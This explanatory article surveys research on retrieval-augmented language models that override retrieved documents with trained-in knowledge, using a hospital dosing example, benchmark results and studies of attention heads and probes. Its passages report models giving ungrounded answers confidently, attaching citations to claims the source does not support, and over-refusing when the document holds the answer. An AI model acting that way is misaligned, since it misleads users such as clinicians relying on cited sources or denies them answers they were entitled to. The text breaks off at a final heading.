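# Language models that override retrieved text with their own knowledge, and the use of refusal instructions, JSON citations and verifier models against it

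## Retrieved text, trained-in knowledge and what counts as overriding

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search finds documents and a language model receives them before answering a question. A hospital can use RAG to answer staff questions from its own dosing guidelines, and a software company can do the same with its manuals. The operator can change the documents without retraining the model, and a reader can look up where an answer came from. But the model also learned a great deal in training, and RAG does not force it to ignore that knowledge. It may receive a page with one answer and give a different one, in the same confident tone it uses when it follows the page.

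### How a RAG system produces an answer

*Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) presents the standard pipeline as an algorithm whose first half runs offline, before anyone asks a question. An embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector), processes every document in the collection and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The system stores these vectors in an index.

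When a question arrives, the rest runs in order:

1. **Search.** The system turns the question into a vector too, and picks the *k* documents whose vectors match it best, where *k* is a number the operator sets. The usual measure of a match is the dot product of the two vectors. Older keyword methods such as BM25 score a document by the words it shares with the question, with more weight on rare words and a correction for length.
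2. **Prompt assembly.** Software joins the question and the *k* documents into one text, usually with instructions around them. The retrieved text in the prompt is the *context*.
3. **Generation.** The model takes in the prompt and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary.
4. **Checking.** This step is optional, and the algorithm of Sunil and colleagues stops before it. A system that includes it compares the finished answer with the context before showing it to anyone.

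The search step ranks documents by their resemblance to the question. A page about the right drug that never mentions a maximum dose can rank first, and so can a false page, because similarity of meaning is a poor guide to truth. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 facts from the database Wikidata and made a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated sentence for each. They then ran the sentences through two public embedding models and plotted the resulting vectors in three dimensions. With the smaller model, the three kinds of sentence formed a single overlapping cluster. With the larger one, they began to separate, but the border was blurred. Reducing the vectors to three dimensions may hide some structure, and a simple projection trained for the purpose did separate the contradictions from the paraphrases. An ordinary search has no such projection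 and ranks documents by the similarity of the original vectors.

### The model's own answer

A model that generates an answer from retrieved text draws on both that text and what it learned in training. Ye and colleagues write this as p(y | q, c; θ), the probability of an answer y given the question q, the context c (here, the retrieved text) and the model's parameters θ, the numbers set in training. Without the context, the model can still answer, using p(y | q; θ). The *prior* is the answer the model would give from training alone, together with the probability it assigns to that answer.

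It is easy to lose sight of θ. Sunil and colleagues include it in their formula for a model without retrieval, and then write the RAG version as

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, d) · P(d | x),

where x is the question and the sum runs over the retrieved documents d. Each document contributes the answers it makes likely, weighted by how well it matched the question. The θ has gone from the notation, although the same parameters still do the generating. Read quickly, the formula suggests that the answer depends on the question and the documents and nothing else.

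Suppose a hospital document gives the maximum daily dose of a drug as 20 mg, but the model answers 40 mg when asked without the document. This is a *knowledge conflict*, in which the context and the prior give different answers. The probability the model assigns to its answer also matters. One model might put 95% on 40 mg, while another puts 30% on it and spreads the rest over a dozen other doses. Both have 40 mg as their top answer, but the second is much less confident in it.

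The two numbers could differ for several reasons. A regulator may have lowered the limit after the model's training ended, or the hospital may set a stricter limit for frail patients. The document may contain a misprint. The model may have mixed up two drugs with similar names. Often the prompt doesn't contain enough information to determine which of these happened.

### Grounded and correct

An answer is *grounded* if the context supports it and *correct* if it is true of the world, and it can be either without the other. In the example, 20 mg is grounded even if the page has a misprint, and 40 mg is ungrounded even if it is the correct dose.

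Researchers measure correctness and groundedness with different metrics, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other. Ye and colleagues test correctness by comparing the model's answer with a reference answer, counting exact matches and overlapping words. They use separate scores for what they call faithfulness, which is roughly groundedness, and one of these scores comes from a GPT model acting as judge.

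Which property matters depends partly on what the user is asking. A nurse who asks "What is the maximum daily dose?" may want to know the limit in the hospital's guideline, in which case a grounded answer is also correct, assuming the search found the current version. But the nurse may instead want to know how much of the drug is safe, and then the guideline is only evidence and can be wrong.

An *override* is an answer the model gives from its prior when the context contradicts that answer or does not contain it. The table applies this definition to the main cases.

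| Case | In the dose example | Answer from the context | Answer from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context right, prior wrong | Document 20 mg, prior 40 mg, true limit 20 mg | Grounded and correct | Override, incorrect |
| Context wrong, prior right | Document 20 mg, prior 40 mg, true limit 40 mg | Grounded, incorrect | Override, correct |
| Both right | Document, prior and true limit all 20 mg | Grounded and correct | The same answer, so no override |
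| Context silent | No maximum in the document, prior 40 mg | None available | Override, correct only if the true limit is 40 mg |

An override can be correct, because the term describes where an answer came from and what the context contained, not whether the answer was right. When the document misprints the limit, for example, the override matches the real one.

People tend to forget the case where the document is silent. If the document gives no figure and the model answers 40 mg, that is still an override, because the user asked a system that answers from hospital documents and got a figure that no hospital document contains. The answer can pass for harmless help because it doesn't contradict anything in the document.

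When the retrieved text and the model's trained-in knowledge are both right, the output can't show which one the model used. A model that ignored every document would still appear to follow the documents on such questions, so an experiment on overriding has to include cases where the two sources differ. Ye and colleagues do this by pairing each question in two of their datasets with a "golden" context that contains the right answer, an irrelevant context, or a conflicting one. If both sources are wrong in different ways, an answer from trained-in knowledge is still an override.

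The literature uses "override" in different ways. Ye and colleagues report a rate of "misleading-context overrides", which seems to count cases where a wrong context displaces a correct prior. In the table, "override" always means the reverse, that the prior displaces the context.

### Four answers to the dose question

Suppose a nurse asks for the maximum daily dose, and page 3 of the retrieved document gives it as 20 mg. The model might produce any of these:

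- **A grounded answer:** "The maximum daily dose is 20 mg."
- **An override:** "The maximum daily dose is 40 mg."
- **An override that carries a citation:** "The maximum daily dose is 40 mg (source: hospital dosing guide, page 3)."
- **A refusal:** "The document does not give a maximum daily dose."

*Refusal* here means declining to answer because the context does not settle the question, not declining a dangerous request. The refusal in the list is a mistake, called an *over-refusal*, because the 20 mg line on page 3 contains the answer. If the document lacked that line, the same refusal would be correct.

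The grounded answer and the plain override differ by one digit, and nothing in the override's wording would make the nurse suspicious. The version with a citation is arguably worse, because the reference to page 3 looks like evidence that the answer has already been checked, and the nurse would have to open page 3 to find out that it hasn't.

Real answers often mix retrieved text with trained-in knowledge. A model might write that the hospital's limit is 20 mg and add that 40 mg is usual elsewhere. The first claim is grounded in the retrieved text and the second comes from trained-in knowledge, so each claim needs its own label, as a single label for the whole answer would mislead.

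### Overconfidence without documents

Overconfidence means answering when the model lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. It overlaps with overriding, but either can occur without the other. A model may override a document with trained-in knowledge that is well supported and true, and it may make up an answer when it has no document to override.

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures this tendency to guess. The firm's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, lists 3,000 open-answer questions in the current version, with no tools allowed. They cover fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A model may answer or admit that it does not know. The figure of interest is what the firm calls the hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

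incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted).

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right. The denominator excludes correct answers, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of all the model's answers were false.

Rates differed widely among leading models in the fall of 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with high reasoning, and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

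Lack of knowledge does not explain the high rates. GPT-6.2 Astra answered the second-largest share of questions correctly, after Claude Fable 5.2. In the October scores, Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right and answered 11% of the remaining 42% wrongly, which is about 5% of all questions. For Claude Opus 5.5, the firm gives a rate of 50% and a net score of 48 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), which implies about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus 5.5 therefore answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but also gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

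The same pattern appeared when the benchmark was new. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating, Cameron and colleagues (2025) found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high effort both answered 39% of questions correctly, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Artificial Analysis has since replaced many of the questions, so those rates are not directly comparable with the 2026 ones. In its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the firm blamed the way developers usually test models. A test that rewards right answers and does not penalize wrong ones encourages a model to attempt every question. AA-Omniscience deducts a point for a wrong answer and none for abstaining.

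The effort setting may also matter. In October the firm reported 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon with high effort, and by December its results page listed 4% with medium effort. This comparison covers only one model on two different dates, which is too little evidence to draw a conclusion.

None of these figures measures how often a model overrides retrieved text, because the test supplies no documents to contradict. It measures guessing, so the figures don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon would follow a supplied page faithfully. The results are probably most relevant to the case of the silent document, since a model that fills gaps when it has no text at all seems likely to fill them when the text lacks the answer, though AA-Omniscience does not test this. The benchmark also cannot distinguish a wild guess from a firm false belief. A model that learned 40 mg from a hundred outdated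 web pages, and is 95% confident in it, is hardly guessing in the everyday sense, but its wrong answer would count the same.

### Three countermeasures

A refusal instruction is the part of the prompt that tells the model to answer only from the context and to decline if the answer is not there. It most directly addresses cases where the retrieved document doesn't contain the answer, because it gives the model an acceptable alternative to answering from its trained-in knowledge.

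JSON is a common data format with labelled fields that software can read. When a model has to answer in JSON with citations, it puts a reference to a source passage beside each claim, so a person or a program can look up the passage. Even if the passage agrees with the claim, the model may not have used it to write the claim.

A *verifier* is a separate model that receives the finished answer along with the context and judges whether the context supports the answer. Given the hospital document, it should reject 40 mg, even if the document has the misprint and 40 mg is the true limit.

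## When models keep their own answer against the text

Estimates of how often a language model overrides a document range from almost never to about half the time. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) found models repeating answers from training when the passage in the prompt gave a different one. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found models taking the document's answer almost every time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, summarizes the results as models keeping the trained answer 47% of the time in the first study and following the document 96% of the time in the second. Both results can be right because the researchers made their false documents in very different ways.

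### Swapped names and invented passages

Longpre and colleagues took a question and a passage containing its answer, then used software to replace every mention of the answer with another name of the same type, such as one place with another. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917. Asked whom the US fought in World War I, the model still answers "Germany". The date and the mention of the war still fit Germany, so most of the passage supports the original answer.

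The researchers counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. Their main measure is the memorization ratio,

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s),

where p_o is the share of answers that give the original name and p_s the share that give the substitute. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither, and there were many of those.

Models keep their own answer at widely different rates, which a single figure such as 47% doesn't show. A model trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, gave the original answer instead of the one in the altered passage in up to 20% of cases. For a model trained on questions about news articles, the rate reached 75%. The rate also depended heavily on whether the model had seen the answer in its question-answering training. In one comparison it was 29.5% on the training questions and 1.5% on new questions whose answers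 never appeared in training. Adding altered passages to the training data cut the 29.5% to 2.6%. On familiar material, the rate also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. These were T5 models that the researchers had fine-tuned on some of the answers they later tested, so the rates are a poor guide to how a current chat model behaves.

Xie and colleagues first asked a model each question without any document and had it write out its answer with supporting background. They then picked a different answer and had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting it, rather than editing an existing one. In one such passage, Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace and a listing on the government's website. A separate classifier checked that each passage supported its false answer. The researchers also dropped any question on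 which the model changed its answer after reading its own background text, since that suggested a weak prior.

The same models then received both kinds of document. They often kept their own answers when the document only had a name swapped. For example, given "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. With the invented passages, the models mostly switched. When two invented passages were the only evidence, the memorization ratio on PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works, was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. The 3.7% matches the "96% following" in the later summary, though the ratio excludes "uncertain" answers. This comparison is better evidence than the gap between the two studies, because only the documents changed.

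Results were different when the prompt included passages supporting each answer. With one passage on each side, GPT-4 chose its own answer in 65% of cases, and in about 80% for the most popular subjects. When two passages opposed its answer and one agreed, it chose its own in 50%. These are not strictly overrides, since one of the passages contains the model's answer. But a real search usually returns several documents, and one that agrees with the model's prior answer may be enough for the model to keep it. An older study, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), found a similar lean toward the original answer when only some of the passages were altered. When all of them were altered, the memorization ratio was still 2% to 15%.

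### Models that have already answered

Jeripity Venkata put 450 PopQA questions to five newer models. The questions fall into three equal groups by their subject's monthly Wikipedia views: obscure (27 to 373), middling, and well-known (2,893 and up). For each question, a program picked a false answer of the right type and stated it as fact in one sentence. For example, for an obscure film directed by Gus Trikonis, the sentence named David Nutter as the director.

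Each model answered every question four ways:

1. with no document;
2. with the false sentence in front of the question;
3. with the false sentence and a reminder, "You said", followed by the model's earlier answer;
4. in a two-turn conversation, where the earlier answer stands as the model's own previous message and the user then writes "New source disagrees" and gives the sentence.

This took 8,970 calls over four passes, the last of which left out six questions. Another 1,000 calls tested two instructions on 100 questions, for a total of 9,970. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence.

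| Model | Sentence alone | Two-turn, all facts | Two-turn, obscure | Two-turn, well-known | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

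When given only the sentence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 almost never overrode it. After stating their own answer first, they departed from the sentence about 15% of the time. Departures include hedging and naming a third person as well as overrides. DeepSeek V3 hedged or named a third person in 25.5% of the two-turn cases, which leaves only about a fifth as true overrides. The other models did so in 0.7% to 5.9% of cases.

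The reminder alone had much less effect. With "You said" in the prompt, GPT-5.5 still followed the sentence 98.2% of the time and Claude 94.2%. Jeripity Venkata concludes that these models treat the reminder as the user's claim, and that only an answer in the model's own turn really competes with the text. That may be right, but some of the drop could come from the words "New source disagrees", which appear only in the two-turn prompt. The two-turn situation is ordinary in a chat product. For example, a nurse asks for a dose, the model answers 40 mg without searching, and a follow-up question brings in a page that gives 20 mg.

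Models were less likely to give up their own answer when the fact was well known. For the two-turn condition, the study fits a logistic regression that predicts whether a model follows the document from the logarithm of page views. The coefficients for the five models run from −0.38 to −0.50, which means that when page views rise by a factor of about 2.7, the odds of following the document fall by about 32% to 39%.

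Suppose a model follows the false sentence 95% of the time for a film with 100 monthly views, which is odds of 19 to 1. With Claude's coefficient of −0.39, the odds would fall to about 7.7 to 1 (89%) for a film with 1,000 monthly views and about 3.1 to 1 (76%) for one with 10,000. The effect is doubtful for Gemini. It has the steepest coefficient, but its rate barely differs between the groups, and the effect is no longer significant when hedged answers count as a separate outcome.

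Page views are a proxy for how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. Jeripity Venkata also tried a proxy for how settled a fact is, the number of edits to the subject's Wikidata entry, but it predicted nothing. However, this number includes edits to the whole entry, not just to the fact in question, and most of the questions are about the directors of films and the authors of books, which don't change. The result could differ for facts that do change, such as dosing limits and office-holders.

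The instruction had the largest effect. When the prompt told the models to answer "based ONLY on the following document", all five followed the false sentence nearly every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the three closed models followed the false sentence in 6% to 12% of cases, while Llama and DeepSeek still did so in 51% and 71%. Claude and GPT-5.5 evidently still had their own answer available when they repeated the false sentence 98% or 99% of the time.

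These findings come from one author's experiment with short factual questions and single-sentence contexts. Unlike a ten-page guideline, a bare assertion is easy to read and contains nothing that could contradict it. The study also did not vary the quality of the false document, so its explanation of the older contradiction depends on the comparison by Xie and colleagues.

Some of the randomly drawn answers were absurd. One sentence named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul, and Llama rejected it. Jeripity Venkata treats such cases as a nuisance in the data, but an earlier benchmark was designed to measure this effect.

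### Implausible values and confident priors

The *ClashEval* benchmark (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) has 1,294 questions in six areas, including 249 on drug doses from a reference site that clinicians use. Each question came with a page that answered it correctly. The researchers then altered the answer on the page. They multiplied doses, sports records and figures from the news by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century. They made slight, significant and comical changes to names and places, so that "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

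One of the dose questions is about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a drug for agitation. The correct answer is 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It adopted the document's figure when that was correct (30 mg) or moderately wrong (45 mg), but kept its own wrong answer when the document's figure was further off (3, 12 or 300 mg).

Across the benchmark, too, the further an altered value was from the truth, the less often models adopted it. When the alterations were the same size, Claude Opus adopted wrong values 30% less often than GPT-4o.

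Models were also less likely to adopt the document's answer when they gave their own answer a higher probability. For three models with available token probabilities, Wu and colleagues compared the average probability of the tokens in the answer given without a document with how often the model later followed the document. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45. At −0.45, a 10-percentage-point higher probability for the model's own answer goes with a 4.5-point lower chance of adopting the document's answer.

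Confidence was a poor reason to keep an answer, because confident answers were often wrong. On the drug questions, GPT-4o's answers had an average probability of 82%, but only 58% were correct.

Unlike the false-document studies, *ClashEval* also includes cases where the document is right and the model's own answer is wrong. In those cases, the six models kept their own answer only 4% to 7% of the time. When the document was wrong and the model's own answer was right, Claude Opus kept its answer in 59% of cases and took the document's in 31%, while GPT-4o kept its answer in 33% and took the document's in 61%. The remaining answers matched neither.

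Claude Opus overrode wrong documents 59% of the time and right ones 4% of the time, partly because many of the wrong documents contained an obvious error, such as a value ten times too large or a comical name. A subtle error, like 45 mg instead of 30 mg, is much harder to catch.

With four more retrieved documents, GPT-4o kept its own correct answer over a false document 54% of the time, up from 36%. It still kept a wrong answer over a true document only about 4% of the time. When the document was right and Claude Opus's own answer was wrong, the extra documents raised the share of its responses that matched neither from 6% to 16%.

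Wu and colleagues also compared the probabilities the model gave its answers with and without the document, adjusted for the different spread of the two scores, and kept whichever answer ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62% to 75%, but the model kept a wrong prior answer about four times as often. The models date from 2024, and the dataset contains far more errors than a normal document collection, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold in a working system.

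### Fluent passages about magnetic wood

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) found that long, well-written false passages don't always change a model's answer. One of its tests has about 1,000 multiple-choice questions from grade-school science. For each, a language model wrote several paragraphs of invented evidence for a false answer. For a question about why a tree branch floats on water, it wrote that wood is magnetic and that early shipbuilders made use of this.

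Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly. When given the passages and told to use only the information in them, it chose the answer the passage supported 47.5% of the time. People scored 95% on a sample, so the passages were clear enough. GPT-4o may have chosen a third option in some of the other cases, but it probably kept its own answer in most of them because the facts were so familiar.

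That seems inconsistent with the five models that followed a false sentence every time when told to use only the document. The models in the later study are newer, which may explain part of the difference. The facts also differ in kind. The claim that David Nutter directed some obscure film contradicts nothing else a model has learned, whereas magnetic wood contradicts most of what it has learned about wood, magnets and ships. Xie and colleagues found something similar in 50 cases where models had rejected an invented passage. Most involved common sense that is hard to override, or a passage that did not directly contradict the model's prior knowledge.

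Newer models also tend to accept plausible false claims. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, November 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models on passages from *FaithEval*, passages from Xie and colleagues, and new passages. The new passages argue for wrong answers to advanced exam questions in psychology, economics and health, and the researchers kept only questions that every model could reliably answer without a passage. The models followed the passage in most cases on every set except *FaithEval*. They accepted the new passages most often, especially those on psychology.

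### Models that read the document badly

A model can also give an ungrounded answer because it reads the text poorly, even when it has no strong prior answer of its own. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters. In the main experiment, each of 756 questions came with a passage that contained the correct answer. The largest model in that experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it could not answer without the passage. In 61% of its failures the output had no meaningful overlap with the passage, and in 24% it declined to answer.

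The extra text seems to have disrupted the model's recall without supplying a usable replacement, even though the result looks like overriding. On questions the model could answer alone, adding a passage with the correct answer cut its accuracy from 100% to 58%. If the model had kept to its own knowledge, it would still have answered these questions correctly.

The 14.6% figure is probably too low. The scoring required an exact match, so a correct answer inside a full sentence counted as wrong. Looser scoring raised the figure to about 21%. The models were also compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and a passage qualified if it contained the answer's words, even in an unrelated remark.

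Small models did much better on *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for which annotators reviewed every question and answer and corrected many of them. It has 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program, with 12 questions each. The researchers made ten fictitious versions of each document, replacing the names, dates and numbers but keeping the structure and the reasoning steps. Llama 3.1 8B answered 77% of the questions on the fictitious documents correctly, and two 7-billion-parameter models scored 66% and 76%.

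All nine models in the test did worse on the fictitious versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. The models rarely recited the real facts. Among failed answers to reasoning questions, only 1.0% to 3.2% repeated the real-world answer. For Claude, that is about six or seven of 325 failures. Familiar names apparently help a model work through a document, and accuracy drops by a few points without them.

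The low rate of recited facts calls for caution because a fully fictitious document gives even the Apollo program another name, leaving little to trigger the memorized answer. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the names and numbers, accuracy fell as the share replaced approached half, then partly recovered as that share rose to 100%. Documents that mix familiar subjects with altered facts were the hardest, and a revised edition of a well-known guideline has the same mix.

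### Where overriding is rare and where it is common

Large models now rarely override retrieved text when they get one relevant document with a plausible, clearly stated answer to a short factual question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did so in at most 1% to 2% of cases, and an instruction to use only the document reduced that to about zero. If a hospital's page lists a dose of 20 mg and the model would have answered 40 mg without it, the model will most likely answer 20 mg.

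Models still often keep their own answer when the document contradicts basic knowledge or gives a wildly unlikely value, and when the prompt invites them to use their own judgment. They also do so when they have already stated a well-known fact that the document contradicts. In such cases, even the two strongest models in that study departed from the document up to 29% of the time. Small models also often depart from the text, though often because they read it poorly.

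Users get a warning in only some of these cases. Luo and colleagues asked for a short justification with each answer, and about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict between the document and the model's own knowledge. Those responses were much more likely to keep the model's own answer, so an override in that setting often came with an explanation. A product that shows only an answer such as "40 mg" gives users no explanation. The hidden reasoning of Gemini and the two open models also mentioned conflicts that their answers left out.

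Nearly all of these rates come from tests with false documents, where the model is right to keep its own answer. Operators usually worry about the opposite case, in which the model rejects a true document. The only direct measurement of that here is *ClashEval*'s 4% to 7%, which comes from models that are two years old. The true documents most likely to be rejected are probably those that look wrong, such as a notice that cuts the limit for a well-known drug to a tenth of its old value.

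## What happens inside the model, and what training adds

Many parts of a language model each raise the scores of some words and lower the scores of others. Whether the model gives the document's answer or the one it learned in training depends on the totals, not on any single part. Researchers have switched parts off and seen a model change from one answer to the other, which gives a rough account of how overrides happen. Training, especially a late stage that teaches models which of two answers to prefer, affects how often they happen.

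### How two answers compete for one token

Suppose the retrieved page gives 20 mg, training left the model with 40 mg, and the model has so far written "The maximum daily dose is". It now needs a number. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector for every token in the text and update it in a series of layers. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, write the update for token i in layer ℓ as

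xᵢ(ℓ) = xᵢ(ℓ − 1) + aᵢ(ℓ) + mᵢ(ℓ),

where a comes from the layer's attention heads and m from its feed-forward network. The next token emerges as follows:

1. Each attention head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and adds a weighted mix of their content to the current vector. A head that puts most of its weight on the "20" in the document can copy it to the position where the answer begins.
2. The feed-forward network transforms the vector at one position without looking at any other. Researchers think these networks store many of the associations learned in training, such as the link between a drug's name and 40 mg.
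3. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary.
4. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results.

The table works through this with invented scores and a vocabulary of only three tokens.

| Contribution | "20" | "40" | "10" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads copying from the document | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
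| Stored associations | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Everything else | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total score | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Probability | 71.5% | 26.3% | 2.2% |

If the copying heads add only 2.0 instead of 4.0, the probability of "20" falls to 25% and that of "40" rises to 69%. If the heads still add 4.0 but the stored associations add 5.5 to "40" instead of 3.5, the probabilities are almost the same, at 27% for "20" and 73% for "40". An override can therefore come from weak copying or strong recall, and the answer is "40" in both cases. The odds between the two doses depend only on the difference between their scores, so a modest change in one contribution can reverse the answer.

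In real models, what later layers add depends on what earlier ones added, and the model rescales the vector between layers, so researchers can't simply read off each part's contribution. Instead, they disable or distort a part and see how the answer changes.

### Heads that copy and heads that recall

Jin and colleagues studied two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They picked countries whose capitals each model knew and put a false sentence before the question, such as "The capital of France is Rome." They then blocked the last token's access to different parts of the prompt, in different layers.

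In the early and middle layers, the last token mainly received information about what the question was asking, and in the later layers it received candidate answers. Blocking its access to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, but blocking its access to "France" in the same false sentence made "Paris" less likely. By naming the country, the false sentence helped the model recall the true answer. This may partly explain why Longpre and colleagues' altered passages, which kept every detail except the answer, so often brought back the original answer.

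Jin and colleagues found two kinds of attention heads in the later layers. Memory heads bring in the stored answer, and context heads copy the answer in the prompt. To test their effect, the researchers removed heads of one kind and left the rest of the model unchanged. Across eight models of up to 13 billion parameters, removing context heads raised the average use of the stored answer from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the average use of the context from 50.3% to 88.8%.

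They also gave GPT-2 XL one true and one false sentence together. It chose the answer that matched its memory 97.6% of the time, and in those cases it copied the answer ("Paris") from the true sentence instead of recalling it. The model's prior knowledge seems to have influenced which sentence it followed, as with GPT-4 in the test by Xie and colleagues.

### Answers that lose what the heads copied

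Findings from one-word answers by old models may not apply to a chat model writing several sentences. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) uses two scores to study Llama-2-7B-chat on RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers. Human annotators marked the hallucinations in these answers, meaning statements that the retrieved text contradicts or does not support.

The *external context score* measures how closely an answer resembles the text that a given attention head attends to. For each generated token, the score is the cosine similarity between the token's vector and the average last-layer vector of the 10% of context tokens to which the head gives the most weight. The score for a response is the mean over its tokens.

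The *parametric knowledge score* measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's prediction. The vectors just before and just after the network are each converted into probabilities over the vocabulary, as if the model stopped there. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they become more different.

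For 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, the average context score was higher in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones. The heads most closely linked to hallucination tended to be ones that copy, but the correlations were moderate (0.41 and 0.46). In the later layers, knowledge scores were higher in hallucinated responses.

These are only correlations, and the first is partly built in, since a statement that the text doesn't support will usually resemble the text less. Sun and colleagues therefore added noise to the copying heads' attention and, separately, amplified the late feed-forward networks. Both changes reduced the likelihood of truthful responses more than the same changes to other heads and networks did. Truthful answers evidently depend on these parts, but the test doesn't show that the same parts cause overrides in an unaltered model. The researchers conclude from a further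 analysis that the model more often loses information its heads have attended to than fails to attend to it. In the dose example, the heads would attend to the "20" on the page, but the model would lose it before writing the answer.

The two studies disagree about feed-forward networks. Jin and colleagues found that switching off the late ones had little or no effect on the answer, while Sun and colleagues found that the late ones add too much stored knowledge. The studies used different models, tasks and tests. Switching a network off tests whether the model needs it to produce the answer, while amplifying it tests whether too much of its output does harm, so both results could be right. The memory heads also complicate the usual view that attention heads read the context and feed-forward networks store knowledge. Jin and colleagues suggest that early feed-forward networks add facts about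 France to the vector for "France", and that later heads carry those facts to the answer.

Newer work is more cautious about where a fact is stored. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, argue that attempts to locate knowledge give different results depending on the method and the question, and that a fact's location doesn't reveal how much that part should contribute. SPARK puts a small gate on every feed-forward network instead. The gate multiplies the network's output by

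α = λ · σ(w · h + b),

where h is the current vector, w and b are learned, and σ squeezes its input to between 0 and 1. The constant λ is larger than 1, so a gate can amplify stored knowledge as well as suppress it. All gates start at α = 1, which leaves the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning then adjusts them, rewarding faithful answers, while the rest of the model stays frozen.

Li and colleagues report gains of up to 3.49% over competing methods. These gains support the view that feed-forward networks affect how well a model follows the text, but they are small, and the gates might improve the model's reading rather than suppress stored facts. Other methods leave the networks unchanged and amplify the context's effect on the final token scores.

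### When the model registers that the text lacks the answer

A model can answer from training even when its internal state reflects that the documents don't contain the answer. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) built 7,173 prompts from 2,391 questions. Each prompt had five documents, which together contained the answer, lacked it, or gave two different answers. The researchers replaced real names with invented ones so that training could not supply the answer.

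A simple linear classifier (a "probe") then read the vector of the prompt's last token in one layer and predicted which of the three cases applied. Across 16 models, its accuracy ranged from 69% to 91%, against 33% for guessing. The middle layers were usually the most informative. Prompts that asked the models themselves to answer, refuse or report a conflict mostly did far worse. With OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the probe reached 90% and the best prompt 67%, although with gpt-oss-20b they tied at 82%. Several of the 16 models had not been trained to follow instructions, which put prompting at a disadvantage with those models.

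A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check whether the model used the layer they had chosen, Huq and colleagues replaced that layer's vector with one from another kind of prompt. This noticeably changed 63% to 83% of the generated answers, so the layer affects the output, but the researchers say the signal does not fully explain what the model writes. On answers from RAGTruth, the probes were right 84% to 92% of the time, but their average F1 score, which gives the rarer class equal weight, was only 0.63 to 0.65.

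In this study, "conflict" means that two documents disagree. The names were invented, so the models had no answer from training, and the results don't show whether a model also detects when a document contradicts what it learned in training. The results are most relevant to the case where the retrieved document doesn't state a dose. A model that answers 40 mg there may have had a usable internal signal that the dose was missing.

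### The FaithGap

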